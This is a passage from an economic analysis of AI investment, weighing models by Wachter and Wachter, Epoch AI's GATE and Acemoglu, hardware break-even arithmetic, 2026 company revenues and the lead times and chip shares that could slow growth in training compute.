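In the model, a third of output goes to the owners of capital, so if a dollar of AI capital has to earn 40 cents a year, it must produce $1.20 of output. Multiplying $620 billion by 2.7 adds a little over $1 trillion of capital, which must produce about $1.26 trillion a year, or 5 percent of 2022 GDP. This is Wachter and Wachter's lowest estimate, 5 percentage points of additional growth by 2030, and essentially the output needed to justify what the companies are already spending.

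For the higher estimates, Wachter and Wachter also assume that another jump of the same size may occur in 2029, and again in 2030, each with a probability of 50 percent. They chose 50 percent because it represents the greatest uncertainty, rather than deriving it from the investment data. In their moderate scenario, which has a probability of 25 percent, there is no further jump and AI adds 5 points to GDP. One further jump (50 percent) brings the total to 20 points in the transformative scenario, and two (25 percent) bring it to 58 in the singularity scenario. The paper's introduction gives about 40 points for the singularity scenario, but its abstract and table of results give 58.

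Extra output of this size hardly delays the ceiling. If spending grows 70 percent a year, a 5 percent larger economy would delay it by about a month, a 20 percent larger one by four months, and a 58 percent larger one by about ten months. Wachter and Wachter's expected long-run growth rate of about 7 percent would make little difference either, since compute would then grow 1.4- to 1.6-fold a year if spending on it stayed at a fixed share of output.

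A large AI industry could raise the ceiling more by making it worthwhile to spend a higher share of GDP. In the model, replacing worn-out hardware takes about a fifth of the AI sector's output. The sector would grow from 3 percent of the economy before the boom to 8, 19 or 39 percent in the three scenarios, so it could keep investing roughly 1.7, 4 or 8 percent of GDP. Spending 5 percent of GDP every year would therefore require at least one more jump in productivity, probably somewhat larger than the first.

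In the moderate scenario, investment would settle at $441 billion a year, 60 percent less than the estimate for 2027, even if AI is as productive as its investors now believe. Spending would fall because the companies had finished expanding and were buying only enough equipment to replace what wore out.

Wachter and Wachter admit that the inference depends on companies being right. Managers may be caught in a bubble, as they were in the late 1990s when they laid far more optical fiber than anyone needed. Each company may also be investing as if it will win most of the market, although they can't all do so. To see how much this matters, Wachter and Wachter repeated the calculation for each company as if it expected to be the sole survivor. The spending still implied a twofold jump in productivity for Amazon and a sixfold jump for Oracle. But a bubble would produce the same result, because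 the calculation shows only that each company's spending requires large gains. Wachter and Wachter write that the buildout will be "the largest misallocation of capital in history" if the gains don't come.

Wachter and Wachter consider American railroads the closest precedent. The network grew from 9,000 miles in 1850 to 254,000 in 1916, while GDP per person nearly tripled. Companies later abandoned 63 percent of the network, but not until decades after the boom. The comparison is too favorable to AI in one respect, because a railroad built too early could still be used when demand caught up, whereas a chip lasts only four years.

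It would also be circular to use Wachter and Wachter's model to judge whether economic growth could lift the ceiling by justifying more investment, because the model derives the growth from the investment. The model is useful for working out what investors must believe, but it can't provide independent evidence that they are right.

### A model that would invest $25 trillion at once

Epoch AI started instead from what computing power can do. *GATE* (2025), short for Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model, links three steps. Investment in chips and research increases the compute available for training and running AI, with better algorithms counted as additional compute. More compute lets AI perform a larger fraction of the tasks that people do for pay. Automation raises output, and some of the additional output is reinvested in AI. An imaginary planner decides each year how much the world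 should consume and invest to maximize the value of consumption over time.

With the default settings, the planner's best choice for 2025 was to invest $25 trillion in AI, which is 24 percent of world output and about 65 times what the five companies spent. The amount is so large because, as Potlogea and Ho (2025) explain in *AI and explosive growth redux*, workers around the world earn about $50 trillion a year, and AI could capture much of that by automating all their tasks. Getting there even a year earlier would be worth trillions, so a very large upfront investment can pay for itself.

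Growth also speeds up long before AI can do every task. In the default simulation, it can exceed 20 percent a year when AI has automated only 30 percent of tasks, and it passes 30 percent a year when AI has automated between 50 and 70 percent. GATE accounts for the usual objection, which is that the remaining tasks become bottlenecks. Even if AI designs a building in seconds, for example, people still have to pour the concrete. Potlogea and Ho were surprised at how little these bottlenecks slowed growth, even when they made them much more severe. In a review of the model, the economist Ben Golub praised it for taking these limits seriously, which he thought many technology leaders fail to do.

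But the model's makers do not believe its numbers. The default simulation has the world economy growing by 23 percent in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho consider extremely unlikely. The hosts of the podcast episode *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics* found the model's results just as hard to believe. In a later article, Epoch AI called the $25 trillion figure dubious, and it wrote in its 2025 report on its own work that it would need to calibrate the model with real data to produce realistic predictions.

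Potlogea and Ho tried to find out why investment in the model is so much higher than actual investment. AI companies capture only part of the benefit of their research because others can copy it, which should make them invest less. Adding this effect to the model barely changed investment for 2025. They then added a 50 percent chance that AI never automates more than 30 percent of tasks, which cut investment to about 15 percent of world output, still far above the real figure. They also mentioned possible regulation, special taxes on AI profits, the unknown cost of robots and a general reluctance to bet on something unprecedented, but they could not say which of these accounts for most of the gap.

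The planner is probably a large part of the explanation. A planner who acts for the whole world has no competitors, can't go bankrupt and never has to persuade a lender. The *GATE* paper acknowledges that the model leaves out markets, including prices, wages and interest rates. The model also ignores any shortage of training data and treats physical and mental tasks alike. Epoch AI points out that real investors spend in steps and look at the returns before each new one, because overestimating the returns on a thousandfold expansion would be ruinous. When Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, tried to raise $7 trillion for AI infrastructure in early 2024, investors and chip manufacturers reacted with disbelief.

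Potlogea and Ho still take the result as some evidence that the world invests too little in AI. That inference seems weak, because the model's figure differs from actual investment by a factor of 65 and nobody can fully explain the gap. The finding about bottlenecks is more useful because it held up under several attempts to weaken it. Even with all the optional frictions included, among them one in which workers who lose their tasks never find others, output in the model grows by 12 percent a year when AI has automated 40 percent of tasks.

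Even if the planner were right about the ceiling, the present trend would not last much longer. AI spending is now near 1 percent of world output. At 70 percent growth a year, it would reach 24 percent in a little over six years, around 2032.

Physical limits might slow growth before then. The *GATE* paper cites a finding by Erdil and Schneider-Joseph that the time needed to move data between chips could severely limit training runs beyond about 10^28 to 10^31 FLOP, a problem that more spending would not directly solve.

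### The case for small gains

The economist Daron Acemoglu came to a very different conclusion in 2024. According to Wachter and Wachter, he estimated that AI would raise total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from given amounts of labor and capital, by about 0.7 percentage points over ten years. Potlogea and Ho report that he estimated AI would raise US GDP by less than 2 percent over the same period.

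Acemoglu estimates the economic gains from AI by considering which tasks it can do, how much cheaper it makes them and how large a part of the economy they account for. If AI made tasks worth 5 percent of GDP 14 percent cheaper, for example, the savings would equal 0.7 percent of GDP. A large gain within an occupation can still be small nationally if few people work in that occupation or if AI does only part of the job.

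Wachter and Wachter's moderate scenario is about three times as high as Acemoglu's estimate for GDP. They call it an order of magnitude higher than such estimates, which overstates the disagreement because their 5 points are growth in GDP, including the contribution of additional capital, while his 0.7 points are productivity alone.

Even so, Wachter and Wachter and Acemoglu can hardly both be right about the investment. In Wachter and Wachter's model, the AI capital of 2027 has to earn about $670 billion a year. Acemoglu's upper figure for the gain ten years from now is 2 percent of US GDP, or $630 billion, which would be too little even if the owners of the hardware took all of it and left nothing for workers or customers. They could still make money by selling abroad or by taking business from other companies, neither of which requires the US economy to grow. But a 2 percent larger economy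 would delay the ceiling by only two weeks.

The weakness of Acemoglu's approach is that it needs a list of what AI can do, and the list keeps getting longer. He made his estimate before the rapid growth in demand for AI agents and AI-written software that Epoch AI describes in 2026. Newer task-based work, such as a 2026 paper by Yotzov and colleagues that uses data from firms, can partly correct for this. But Wachter and Wachter find that the investment figures imply much larger gains than even task-based estimates with recent data.

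In a 2025 paper for the Brookings Institution, Kording and Marinescu gave a reason for doubt that does not depend on today's list. If intelligence and physical work need each other, each further increase in intelligence is worth less, and growth from AI eventually reaches a limit. Potlogea and Ho thought GATE had largely answered this objection. However, GATE describes the bottleneck with a single constant number and leaves out the difference between thinking and manual work, which Kording and Marinescu consider decisive. Bottlenecks would naturally be few in a model that treats surgery and plumbing as no harder to automate than bookkeeping.

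### Observations that would separate these views

The predictions are so far apart that some of them will be easy to test.

| Estimate | Additional output | Period | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | Under 2% of US GDP | Ten years | Under 0.2 points |
| Wachter and Wachter, moderate | 5% | 2024 to 2030 | 0.8 points |
| Wachter and Wachter, transformative | 20% | 2024 to 2030 | 2.8 points |
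| Wachter and Wachter, singularity | 58% | 2024 to 2030 | 8.3 points |

GATE's default prediction of 23 percent growth in 2027 will prove right or wrong within about a year, and the singularity scenario would be obvious well before 2030. Acemoglu's estimate and the moderate scenario are much harder to tell apart, because they differ by only 0.6 points of growth a year, and ordinary recessions and recoveries easily move growth by more than that. Doing so would take several years of data, and probably measures of productivity in the industries that use AI most.

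GDP can also be misleading during the construction boom, because building a data center adds to GDP whether or not anyone ever needs it. AI investment accounted for about a fifth of the 2.2 percent growth in US output over the year to the fourth quarter of 2025, according to Pantheon Macroeconomics figures cited by Wachter and Wachter. Better evidence is what companies and households pay for the results, and whether firms that use AI produce more with the same staff. Wachter and Wachter describe the productivity boom as visible in the investment data but not yet in the productivity data.

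A fall in spending after 2027 would be informative, but its meaning would depend on the cause. In the simplest version of Wachter and Wachter's model, the companies invest $1,715 billion in 2028, about 5 percent of US GDP, because another jump in productivity might be coming. If it comes, they invest $5,758 billion in 2029, and if it doesn't, they invest only $741 billion. Real companies can't build or stop that quickly, so Wachter and Wachter also have a version that spreads the adjustment over several years. A fall in spending while sales of AI services kept growing would fit the moderate scenario. Falling sales would suggest that the companies had misjudged the first jump, which is closer to what Acemoglu's estimate implies.

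Interest rates offer only limited evidence of whether people expect an AI boom. People who expect to be much richer have less reason to save, which should push rates up. But uncertainty about the boom makes safe assets more attractive, which pushes rates down. Wachter and Wachter find that the two effects nearly cancel. Under their preferred assumption about how much people dislike risk, the safe interest rate rises by only half a percentage point even when AI dominates the economy, and a change that small could have many other causes.

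The most direct test of the bottlenecks would compare automation with growth. GATE implies growth of at least 12 percent a year once AI has automated 40 percent of tasks. If AI did that share of the world's paid work and output still grew by only 3 or 4 percent a year, the remaining tasks would be limiting growth far more than they do in the model, and Carey's exception would not apply.

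## How disappointing returns would end the growth

Investors pay for more computing capacity only if they expect it to earn back its cost. If they stop expecting that, growth will end long before anyone reaches a spending ceiling. Five American companies are investing $755 billion in 2026. To recover that over five years with a 10 percent return, they need the new assets to earn about $199 billion a year, plus enough to cover power and staff. At their latest quarterly rate, Anthropic and OpenAI together sell about $108 billion of AI services a year. But their sales are growing much faster than the spending, and in late 2026 profit is a bigger worry than demand.

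### What the hardware has to earn

Suppose a company invests I dollars in assets that will earn the same amount every year for n years, and its investors want a yearly return of r. It breaks even if

income needed per year = I × r ÷ (1 − (1 + r)^(−n))

Banks use the same formula to set the payments on a fixed-rate mortgage. For $755 billion, a 10 percent return and five years, it gives:

$755 billion × 0.10 ÷ (1 − 1.10^(−5)) ≈ $199 billion

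If the assets earn for only three years, they need to bring in about $304 billion a year. The required return affects this figure much less. At 15 percent, the rate Wachter and Wachter assume, assets that earn for five years would need to bring in $225 billion a year.

Buildings last much longer than chips. The next table applies Alphabet's split between equipment (65 percent) and buildings (35 percent), as given in Fitzgerald, to all five companies. It also assumes that the buildings earn money for 20 years.

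| Useful life | Income needed per year |
|---|---|
| Equipment 5 years, buildings 20 | $160 billion |
| Equipment 3 years, buildings 20 | $228 billion |
| Equipment 2 years, buildings 20 | $314 billion |

A chip can run for more than five years, but it loses its value sooner because newer chips do more work per dollar and per kilowatt-hour. Eventually the owner would earn more by replacing it. The economist Storm (2025) warns in *The U.S. Is Betting the Economy on ‘Scaling’ AI* that AI chips risk becoming obsolete within two or three years. If they become obsolete in two, the hardware has to earn almost twice as much per year as it would over five.

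So far, chips have held their value better than that. Nvidia introduced the H100 in 2022, and in October 2026 customers still paid $2.74 an hour to rent one, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). At that price, a chip rented every hour of the year brings in $24,000 and would use about $1,500 of electricity at 10 cents a kilowatt-hour. The earlier rough estimate of $7 billion for a data center with 112,000 H100s comes to about $62,000 per chip. Recovering that takes about $16,500 a year over five years or $25,000 a year over three, so the rent would comfortably cover the cost if the chip lasted five years, but not if it lasted three. However, a shortage of chips accounts for part of the rent, and older chips could lose their value quickly if the shortage ended.

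The formula's assumption of a steady income is optimistic, because rents normally fall as better chips arrive. If rents fall as fast as computing gets cheaper, by a factor of 1.3 to 1.49 a year, the $755 billion has to earn $300 billion to $354 billion in its first year to break even over five years. A company that finds its customers a year late would miss the year when rents are highest.

Growth also makes the investment look easier to pay for than it is. While spending rises 70 percent a year, the income needed on the last five years' investment is only about 60 percent of the current year's spending. If spending then levels off, the income needed climbs to 132 percent of annual spending over the next four years. Income therefore has to more than double after the expansion stops, just to pay for what the companies have already built or are replacing.

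### What AI companies earn

| | Second quarter of 2026 | Third quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, revenue | $11.6 billion | $17.0 billion |
| Anthropic, adjusted operating margin | 19% | 15% |
| OpenAI, revenue | $6.7 billion | $10.0 billion |
| OpenAI, adjusted operating margin | −150% | −109% |

*Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's revenue was 12 times what it had been a year earlier, but that quarter-over-quarter growth slowed from about 144 percent to 47 percent. Percentage growth usually slows as a company gets bigger, but the increase in dollars shrank too, from about $6.8 billion to $5.4 billion.

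Anthropic also went from an operating profit of $974 million to an operating loss of $567 million, but this is weak evidence of failing demand. The loss includes a charge of almost $2 billion for matching employees' donations, without which Anthropic would have made about $1.4 billion. It also includes $5 billion for computing capacity on short contracts, according to 财经网's *Anthropic第三季度营收170亿美元* (2026). Anthropic says such capacity now costs much more than capacity under its long contracts, and it is replacing it with long-term capacity. Its commitments now total $895 billion, mostly for computing and infrastructure, which is 22 times its present yearly computing bill. If the payments were spread evenly over ten years, each year's payment would exceed its present yearly revenue.

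OpenAI is much further from profit than Anthropic. Its adjusted operating loss rose to $10.9 billion in the third quarter from $10.1 billion, according to Wall Street Journal reporting cited in Dina's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026). It spent about $2.09 for every dollar of revenue, excluding $2.6 billion of stock-based pay, according to 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026). The revenue gap between the two companies may be smaller than it looks, because Anthropic counts all sales through its cloud partners, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some such sales.

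The cloud companies own most of the hardware, and *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026) reports that in the latest quarter, revenue grew 48 percent at Microsoft's Azure and more than doubled at Google Cloud. Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, said that demand still exceeded supply. But Amazon's free cash flow, the cash left over from operations after capital expenditure, fell from $14.8 billion to minus $42.4 billion within a year. Alphabet's shares fell almost 13 percent, their worst day ever, partly because growth in search revenue had slowed to 12 percent from 19 percent at the start of the year. Some investors fear that AI is drawing users away from Google's search engine. If so, some of Alphabet's AI income replaces search income, and a break-even calculation that counts all of it as new is too favorable.

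Anthropic's computing bill is running at about $40 billion a year, and OpenAI planned to spend $50 billion on computing in 2026, according to Epoch AI. The combined $90 billion from these two best-known customers is less than a third of the roughly $300 billion a year that the five companies' investments of 2025 and 2026 need to earn over five years, and that figure excludes the cost of power and staff. The rest has to come from other cloud customers and from the companies' own products. Meta, for instance, uses many of its chips to choose the posts and advertisements that people see, which can be very profitable without being reported as AI revenue.

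### Whether more compute still improves the models

Returns could disappoint if more compute stops improving models enough, users won't pay for better models, or competition erodes the profit. The evidence on each is quite different, so investors can't treat them as one risk.

Storm expects language models to disappoint. He argues that they complete text by matching patterns and have no sound model of the world, so extra data and chips improve them less and less, and they keep making mistakes on unfamiliar problems. He cites a June 2025 paper in which Apple researchers found that leading models could not solve the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving disks between pegs, even when given the method.

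A single puzzle is weak evidence about the gains from more computing power, and models have kept improving since. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) reports that Kimi K2.6, then the best open model, scored about as well on a combined index of benchmarks as OpenAI's GPT-5 had in August 2025. By April 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had scored 8 points higher than that. Anthropic's newest unreleased model scored far above any model the company had released.

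Storm also weakens his case by making an exception for code generation, which he lists among the specialized tools that already work well and don't need huge data centers. But Landymore (2026) notes in *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* that Anthropic won its corporate customers largely with coding tools. Those tools run on general language models, the kind that Storm expects to fail.

It is less clear how much of the improvement came from larger training runs. Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models with far less compute than Grok 4 took, so an investor might reasonably conclude that record training runs are not worth their price. Even so, Anthropic was so short of computing capacity that it paid a premium for more, and it would still have other uses for chips if larger training runs stopped improving models enough to justify the expense.

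### Whether users pay

In December 2025, Storm thought customers were unlikely to pay enough for "rather modest services". But more than 11,900 customers now each pay Anthropic over $100,000 a year. Its net revenue retention is about 900 percent, which means customers from a year earlier now spend about nine times as much.

There is less evidence that consumers will pay. OpenAI began showing advertisements in its chatbot in February 2026, after Sam Altman had called advertising a last resort. By August, the advertisements were on track to bring in $1 billion a year, about 2 percent of OpenAI's annualized revenue of $50 billion at the end of September. Business customers now provide more than half of the company's revenue.

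Anthropic spends 58 percent of its revenue on computing. At that ratio, AI developers would need sales of at least $343 billion a year to cover the $199 billion, and more once their bills include power and the cloud companies' staff. Software engineers are the heaviest users of AI. There are about 30 million of them, and 47 percent of developers in a 2025 survey used AI daily. If those 14 million people provided all $343 billion, each would need to use $24,000 of AI a year, or almost $100 per working day. That is conceivable for the best-paid engineers, since Apple reportedly lets some of its engineers use up to $300 a day. Most employers would probably not pay that much, so AI developers also need large markets outside software.

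Some of today's AI revenue may also depend on the boom itself. Storm points to "circular" transactions among AI companies. One of his examples of excess is Thinking Machines Lab, a startup that had no product when it raised $2 billion in July 2025 from investors including the chip makers Nvidia and AMD. When a startup spends such money on chips or AI services, the sale is real, but it isn't evidence of demand from outside the industry.

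### Whether competition takes the profit

OpenAI regained momentum in the third quarter partly through aggressive price cuts, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). Price cuts and discounts cost Anthropic about $600 million in revenue between the second and third quarters. Nolan attributes the fall in Anthropic's adjusted margin largely to the expensive short-term computing, but lower prices also contributed. With another $600 million of revenue at the same cost, the margin would have been about 17 percent instead of 15.

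Storm expects Chinese competitors to push prices down while costs rise. In May 2026, the Chinese model Kimi K2.6 cost $4 per million output tokens (a token is a word or piece of a word that a model reads or writes), and GPT-5.5 cost 7.5 times as much. Epoch AI guesses that OpenAI kept about half of its price as gross margin, while Kimi's maker sold close to cost. Customers who don't need the best model therefore have a cheaper alternative, and the best model keeps its advantage only until others catch up. However, OpenAI's margin improved while it was cutting prices, and Anthropic still made an adjusted profit of about $2.5 billion.

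Hardware owners can do well even if AI developers make no profit, as long as the developers pay their rent. xAI agreed to rent its entire Colossus 1 data center and part of Colossus 2 to Anthropic, a competitor, for up to $15 billion a year. Competition between developers may raise rents, because each of them needs chips to keep up. But OpenAI covers more than half of its costs with investors' money, and cloud companies can count on rent from such a developer only as long as its investors expect it to become profitable.

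### Does efficiency reduce spending?

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimated that algorithms become about six times more efficient each year, so the same result takes about a sixth of the compute a year later. If people wanted only the results they already get, most of the chips would soon sit idle. But people also find new uses for AI when results take less compute.

Which effect is larger depends on how strongly use responds to price. Economists measure this by the price elasticity of demand, e, which is roughly the percentage by which use rises when the price falls by 1 percent. If developers pass the whole saving on to users, total compute changes by a factor of

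6^e ÷ 6 = 6^(e − 1)

At an elasticity of 0.5, use rises 2.4-fold and total compute falls by 59 percent. At 1, total compute stays the same, and at 1.5 it grows 2.4-fold. The elasticity for AI is hard to measure because models get better as they get cheaper, and better models would attract customers even if prices stayed the same.

In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that came close to OpenAI's best. DeepSeek had earlier reported that the final training run of V3, the model R1 was built on, cost only $5.6 million. On January 27, Nvidia's shares fell 17 percent and the company lost almost $600 billion in market value. The sellers were in effect betting that the elasticity was below 1, so that cheaper AI would need fewer chips.

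They were wrong about the next two years. Capital expenditure kept rising steeply, and in October 2025 Nvidia became the first company worth $5 trillion. Companies had planned much of their 2025 spending before DeepSeek's release, so it is an imperfect test. Rental prices respond faster, and Epoch AI reports that the price of an hour on a GPU rose by about 30 percent in early 2026. If efficiency gains had left chips idle, that price should have fallen. The increase doesn't prove that the elasticity is above 1, because reasoning models and coding agents, which use far more tokens per task, spread during the same period and would have raised demand anyway.

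Efficiency gains also make it harder for developers to earn back the cost of a particular model. If algorithms became six times more efficient and chips 1.3 to 1.49 times more cost-effective, a competitor could match Grok 4's $490 million training run a year later for $55 million to $63 million. Total spending can therefore keep rising while developers have only a short time to earn back what they spent on each model.

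### Demand for tokens and the price of chips

Epoch AI makes the most detailed case that demand will keep outrunning supply. In its May 2026 article, it estimated how many tokens the world's Nvidia Blackwell chips could produce if all of them ran Kimi K2.6. These chips made up about 40 percent of global AI computing power at the end of 2025. Epoch AI calculated how long the chips would spend on arithmetic and on moving data, then adjusted the result to fit 111 measured runs of a nearly identical model.

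The number of tokens the chips could produce depends on the length of the request, because the model has to store information about all the text it has processed. With 8,000 tokens of input for every 1,000 of output, the chips could produce 20 billion output tokens a second. With 25,000 tokens of input, which is typical for coding agents, they could produce 6 billion, and with 128,000, only 500 million. Epoch AI estimated demand at 200 million to 4 billion tokens a second, growing about tenfold a year, while capacity grows 3.4-fold.

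At these rates, the ratio of demand to capacity grows 2.9-fold each year. For typical coding requests, demand would exceed the Blackwell chips' capacity in less than five months on the highest estimate and in a little over three years on the lowest. For the longest requests, demand on the highest estimate is already eight times what these chips could supply. So even if Epoch AI has both growth rates right, the shortage could begin almost immediately or not until 2029.

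The tenfold growth is also a doubtful measure of demand for chips. It comes mainly from counts of tokens that Google and other companies served, and they could serve only as many as their chips could produce. If served tokens grew tenfold while capacity grew 3.4-fold, either companies kept their chips busier or each token took less computing, perhaps a third as much. Epoch AI acknowledges that it doesn't know which models produced the tokens and that its comparison leaves out efficiency gains. Many of Google's tokens also go into the summaries above search results, which users get for free.

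The rise in rental prices is better evidence, because customers paid those prices. An H100 should lose value every year as better chips arrive, so a 30 percent rise means that demand more than offset a year's progress in chips. Anthropic reduced how much customers could use at peak hours. Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch* reports that TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, planned to spend up to $56 billion on new capacity in 2026, and that its customers wanted still more. By October, the rental market was harder to interpret. The median advertised H100 price was $3.53 an hour, well above the $2.74 recorded in an index of transactions, but the median came from only 36 listings.

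During a shortage, high rents help chip owners recover their costs but reduce the profits of developers who rent, as Anthropic's third quarter shows. If developers then raise their prices, some customers will move to smaller models. Epoch AI expects everyday users to switch and the largest models to be used mainly for work that justifies the price, such as coding.

### Storm, Martens and the size of the bill

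Storm's claim that there is "no world" in which the investment pays off is too strong. He puts planned data center spending at more than $5 trillion over five years. Spread evenly, $5 trillion would have to earn about $1.3 trillion a year once all of it is in use, assuming a five-year life and a 10 percent return. If computing takes 58 percent of AI developers' revenue, they would need annual sales of about $2.3 trillion, 21 times the current combined sales of Anthropic and OpenAI. Reaching that in four years would require sales to grow 2.1-fold a year. OpenAI's revenue almost tripled over the past year, and Anthropic's grew 12-fold. Anthropic's annualized revenue was about $9 billion when Storm wrote and $30 billion four months later. Growth will probably slow considerably as the companies get larger, but Storm has not shown that it must fall below 2.1-fold a year.

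He also infers a bubble from the Shiller ratio, which compares the share prices of large American companies with their average earnings over the previous ten years. The ratio has exceeded 30 in only six periods since 1871, and share prices fell by between 20 and 89 percent after the first five. But the sixth period began in December 2023, and anyone who sold then missed at least two years of gains. The ratio also measures only how expensive shares are, and share prices can fall sharply even if the data centers earn back their cost.

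Martens raised a similar doubt in 2024 by looking at the whole economy. He estimated that productivity in the advanced economies would have to grow 3 percent a year to sustain the training costs he extrapolated to 2030, while estimates of AI's contribution ranged from 0.5 to 10 percent a year. He expected productivity to catch up with costs only slowly and saw a risk of an "economic winter" for AI.

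Martens probably requires more growth than investors need. The advanced economies produce somewhat over $60 trillion a year, so his 3 percent is about $2 trillion of additional output, with a similar gain every year after. Investors need only enough income to cover their costs, and part of it can come from the budgets of other industries without any growth in total output. An AI company that takes half of another company's software sales earns revenue even if its customers produce no more than before. But once developers need trillions of dollars a year, few budgets are large enough to supply it, and Martens's question about productivity becomes hard to avoid.

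In November 2026, investors were still willing to pay high prices for AI companies. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion in the largest stock market listing on record (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026). Its shares closed 17 percent above the offer price on a day when American stock indexes hit seven-month lows (Stan, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*, 2026). The company had been aiming for a valuation of $1.4 trillion, about 20 times its annualized third-quarter revenue, and OpenAI was raising money at a valuation about 30 times its own. In a Bank of America survey a year earlier, more than half of fund managers had said that AI stocks were already in a bubble.

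## How growth could slow gradually

Growth in training compute is likely to slow over the next few years even if investors stay confident in AI. Part of the recent growth came from leading developers taking a larger share of the world's AI chips and training each model for longer, and neither trend can continue indefinitely. Once both end, training compute can grow only as fast as companies make and install chips. In late 2026 the world's AI computing capacity was growing about 2.6-fold a year, while the two best-known developers were still tripling or quadrupling their spending on computing.

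The largest training run is a product of several quantities:

training compute = world capacity × developer's share × part of that share used for the run × length of the run × utilization

Growth rates multiply in the same way. Suppose that in one year world capacity triples, the developer's share of it rises by a third and runs get 1.4 times longer. The largest run then grows 3 × 1.33 × 1.4 = 5.6-fold. Once the share and the length stop rising, its growth slows to threefold a year if capacity keeps tripling, even without any setback or financial loss.

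### Bigger projects take longer

Companies have to decide to build capacity long before they can use it, and this lead time gets longer as projects get bigger. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 how long a developer has to wait at each level of investment:

| What the developer needs | Investment | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rented chips | Under $30 million | Almost none |
| Its own chips | $30 million to $1 billion | Half a year |
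| A new data center | $3 billion | 1 to 2 years |
| A very large data center or power plant | $10 billion to $30 billion | 2 to 3 years |
| A major upgrade of a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| A new advanced chip factory | $300 billion | 4 to 5 years |

As a rule of thumb, each tenfold increase in scale adds about a year. (One passage of the article says eight months, but the table fits a year or slightly more.)

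Growth slows because lead times keep getting longer. If every project took two years, capacity would lag plans by two years but grow just as fast. In 2025 OpenAI was using computing hardware worth over $15 billion, and the value was growing 2.2-fold a year, a rate at which a tenfold increase takes 2.9 years. If lead times lengthen by a year during that increase, it takes 3.9 years, and growth falls to 1.8-fold a year.

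If the trend continued unchanged, OpenAI would have a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030. Epoch AI expects longer lead times to delay it until around 2035, which seems too late by its own rule that lead times grow by a year for each tenfold increase in cost. Going from $15 billion to $1 trillion is 1.8 orders of magnitude, so the lead time should grow by 1.8 years. Even if OpenAI had to wait the additional time twice, one year on the way to $150 billion and 1.8 years on the way to $1 trillion, the cluster would be ready around 2033. The five-year delay is roughly the whole lead time of a project that size, but the trend of 2.2-fold growth already reflects the two years or so that large projects took in 2025.

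Lead times matter more because investors who are unsure of their returns build in steps. A company that first spends $100 billion of a planned $1 trillion, and looks at the results before going on, risks only a tenth as much, but it has to wait between steps. The wait adds little delay when new chips take six months to arrive, but much more when the next step needs a chip factory that takes five years to build, and investors also take longer to learn whether their spending is paying off.

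Epoch AI raises several objections to its own argument. Better benchmarks might let investors predict returns without waiting for them. Some companies also build much faster than usual. xAI, for example, finished its first Colossus data center in 122 days. Companies can apply for permits before they have the money, and robots might one day speed up construction. Epoch AI still expects a slowdown, but says the effect could be half as large as it estimated.

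So far, the evidence from 2026 mostly supports the objections. OpenAI's spending on computing is now growing threefold a year instead of 2.2-fold, according to Epoch AI. In 2025 Epoch AI cited Meta's Hyperion data center, due in late 2029 or 2030, as an example of a long lead time. By June 2026, Epoch AI expected Hyperion to become one of the largest sites in the world at the start of 2028. The two dates may refer to different stages of construction, but the project does not seem to be falling behind.

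Investors have also been willing to commit money before seeing returns. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) uses Anthropic as a case study and concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle. It may become one later. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the combined capital expenditure of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on track to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter of 2026. After that, they would have to draw on savings, borrow or sell new shares. If capital expenditure kept growing 70 percent a year and cash flow grew 25 percent, these sources would have to cover 26 percent of capital expenditure after one year and 46 percent after two. Lenders could then slow the expansion by charging higher interest rates, even without a sudden loss of confidence.

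### The leading developers' share of the world's chips

OpenAI and Anthropic together used only 15 to 20 percent of the world's operating AI capacity at the end of 2025, by the estimate of Epoch AI. They can therefore grow faster than the chip industry for a while by taking over capacity that others would have used. Epoch AI gives an example in which they start with 20 percent and quadruple their computing power every year, while the world's capacity triples. After t years their share is

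20% × (4 ÷ 3)^t

The two companies' share of the world's capacity would reach 41 percent after two and a half years, 84 percent after five, and 100 percent in mid-2031. After that, the two companies could grow no faster than the world's capacity.

The example assumes slightly faster growth in world capacity than Epoch AI's latest figure of 2.6-fold a year. At 2.6-fold, if OpenAI and Anthropic still quadruple their capacity each year, they would reach 80 percent of world capacity in early 2029 and 100 percent that fall. Their growth would then drop from fourfold to 2.6-fold. Slower chip production therefore shortens the time they can grow faster than world capacity and lowers their growth rate afterwards.

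The two companies will never get all the chips. Cloud providers have committed much of their capacity to other customers under long contracts, and Google and Meta need many of their own chips for recommendations and advertising. As the developers' share rises, the remaining capacity will become harder and more expensive to get, so their growth should slow well before the arithmetic limit. Anthropic may already have paid a large premium to rent xAI's Colossus 1. Counting Google DeepMind, Meta's AI laboratory and xAI as well, the leading developers already had somewhat under half of world capacity at the end of 2025, so their combined share can double little more than once.

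The developers' demand could instead make the industry build faster, but fourfold growth would then soon run into the limits on total spending.

Individual training runs can grow faster than a developer's total computing for a while, because the developer can give a run a larger share of its chips. If the final runs take a tenth of a company's computing, as they did of OpenAI's research computing in 2024, the largest run could grow fivefold a year while the company's total grew threefold, until it used everything after four and a half years. The share would have to stop rising earlier, because customers and experiments need chips too, and Epoch AI expects this approach to work for only one or two years.

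### Why training runs can't keep getting longer

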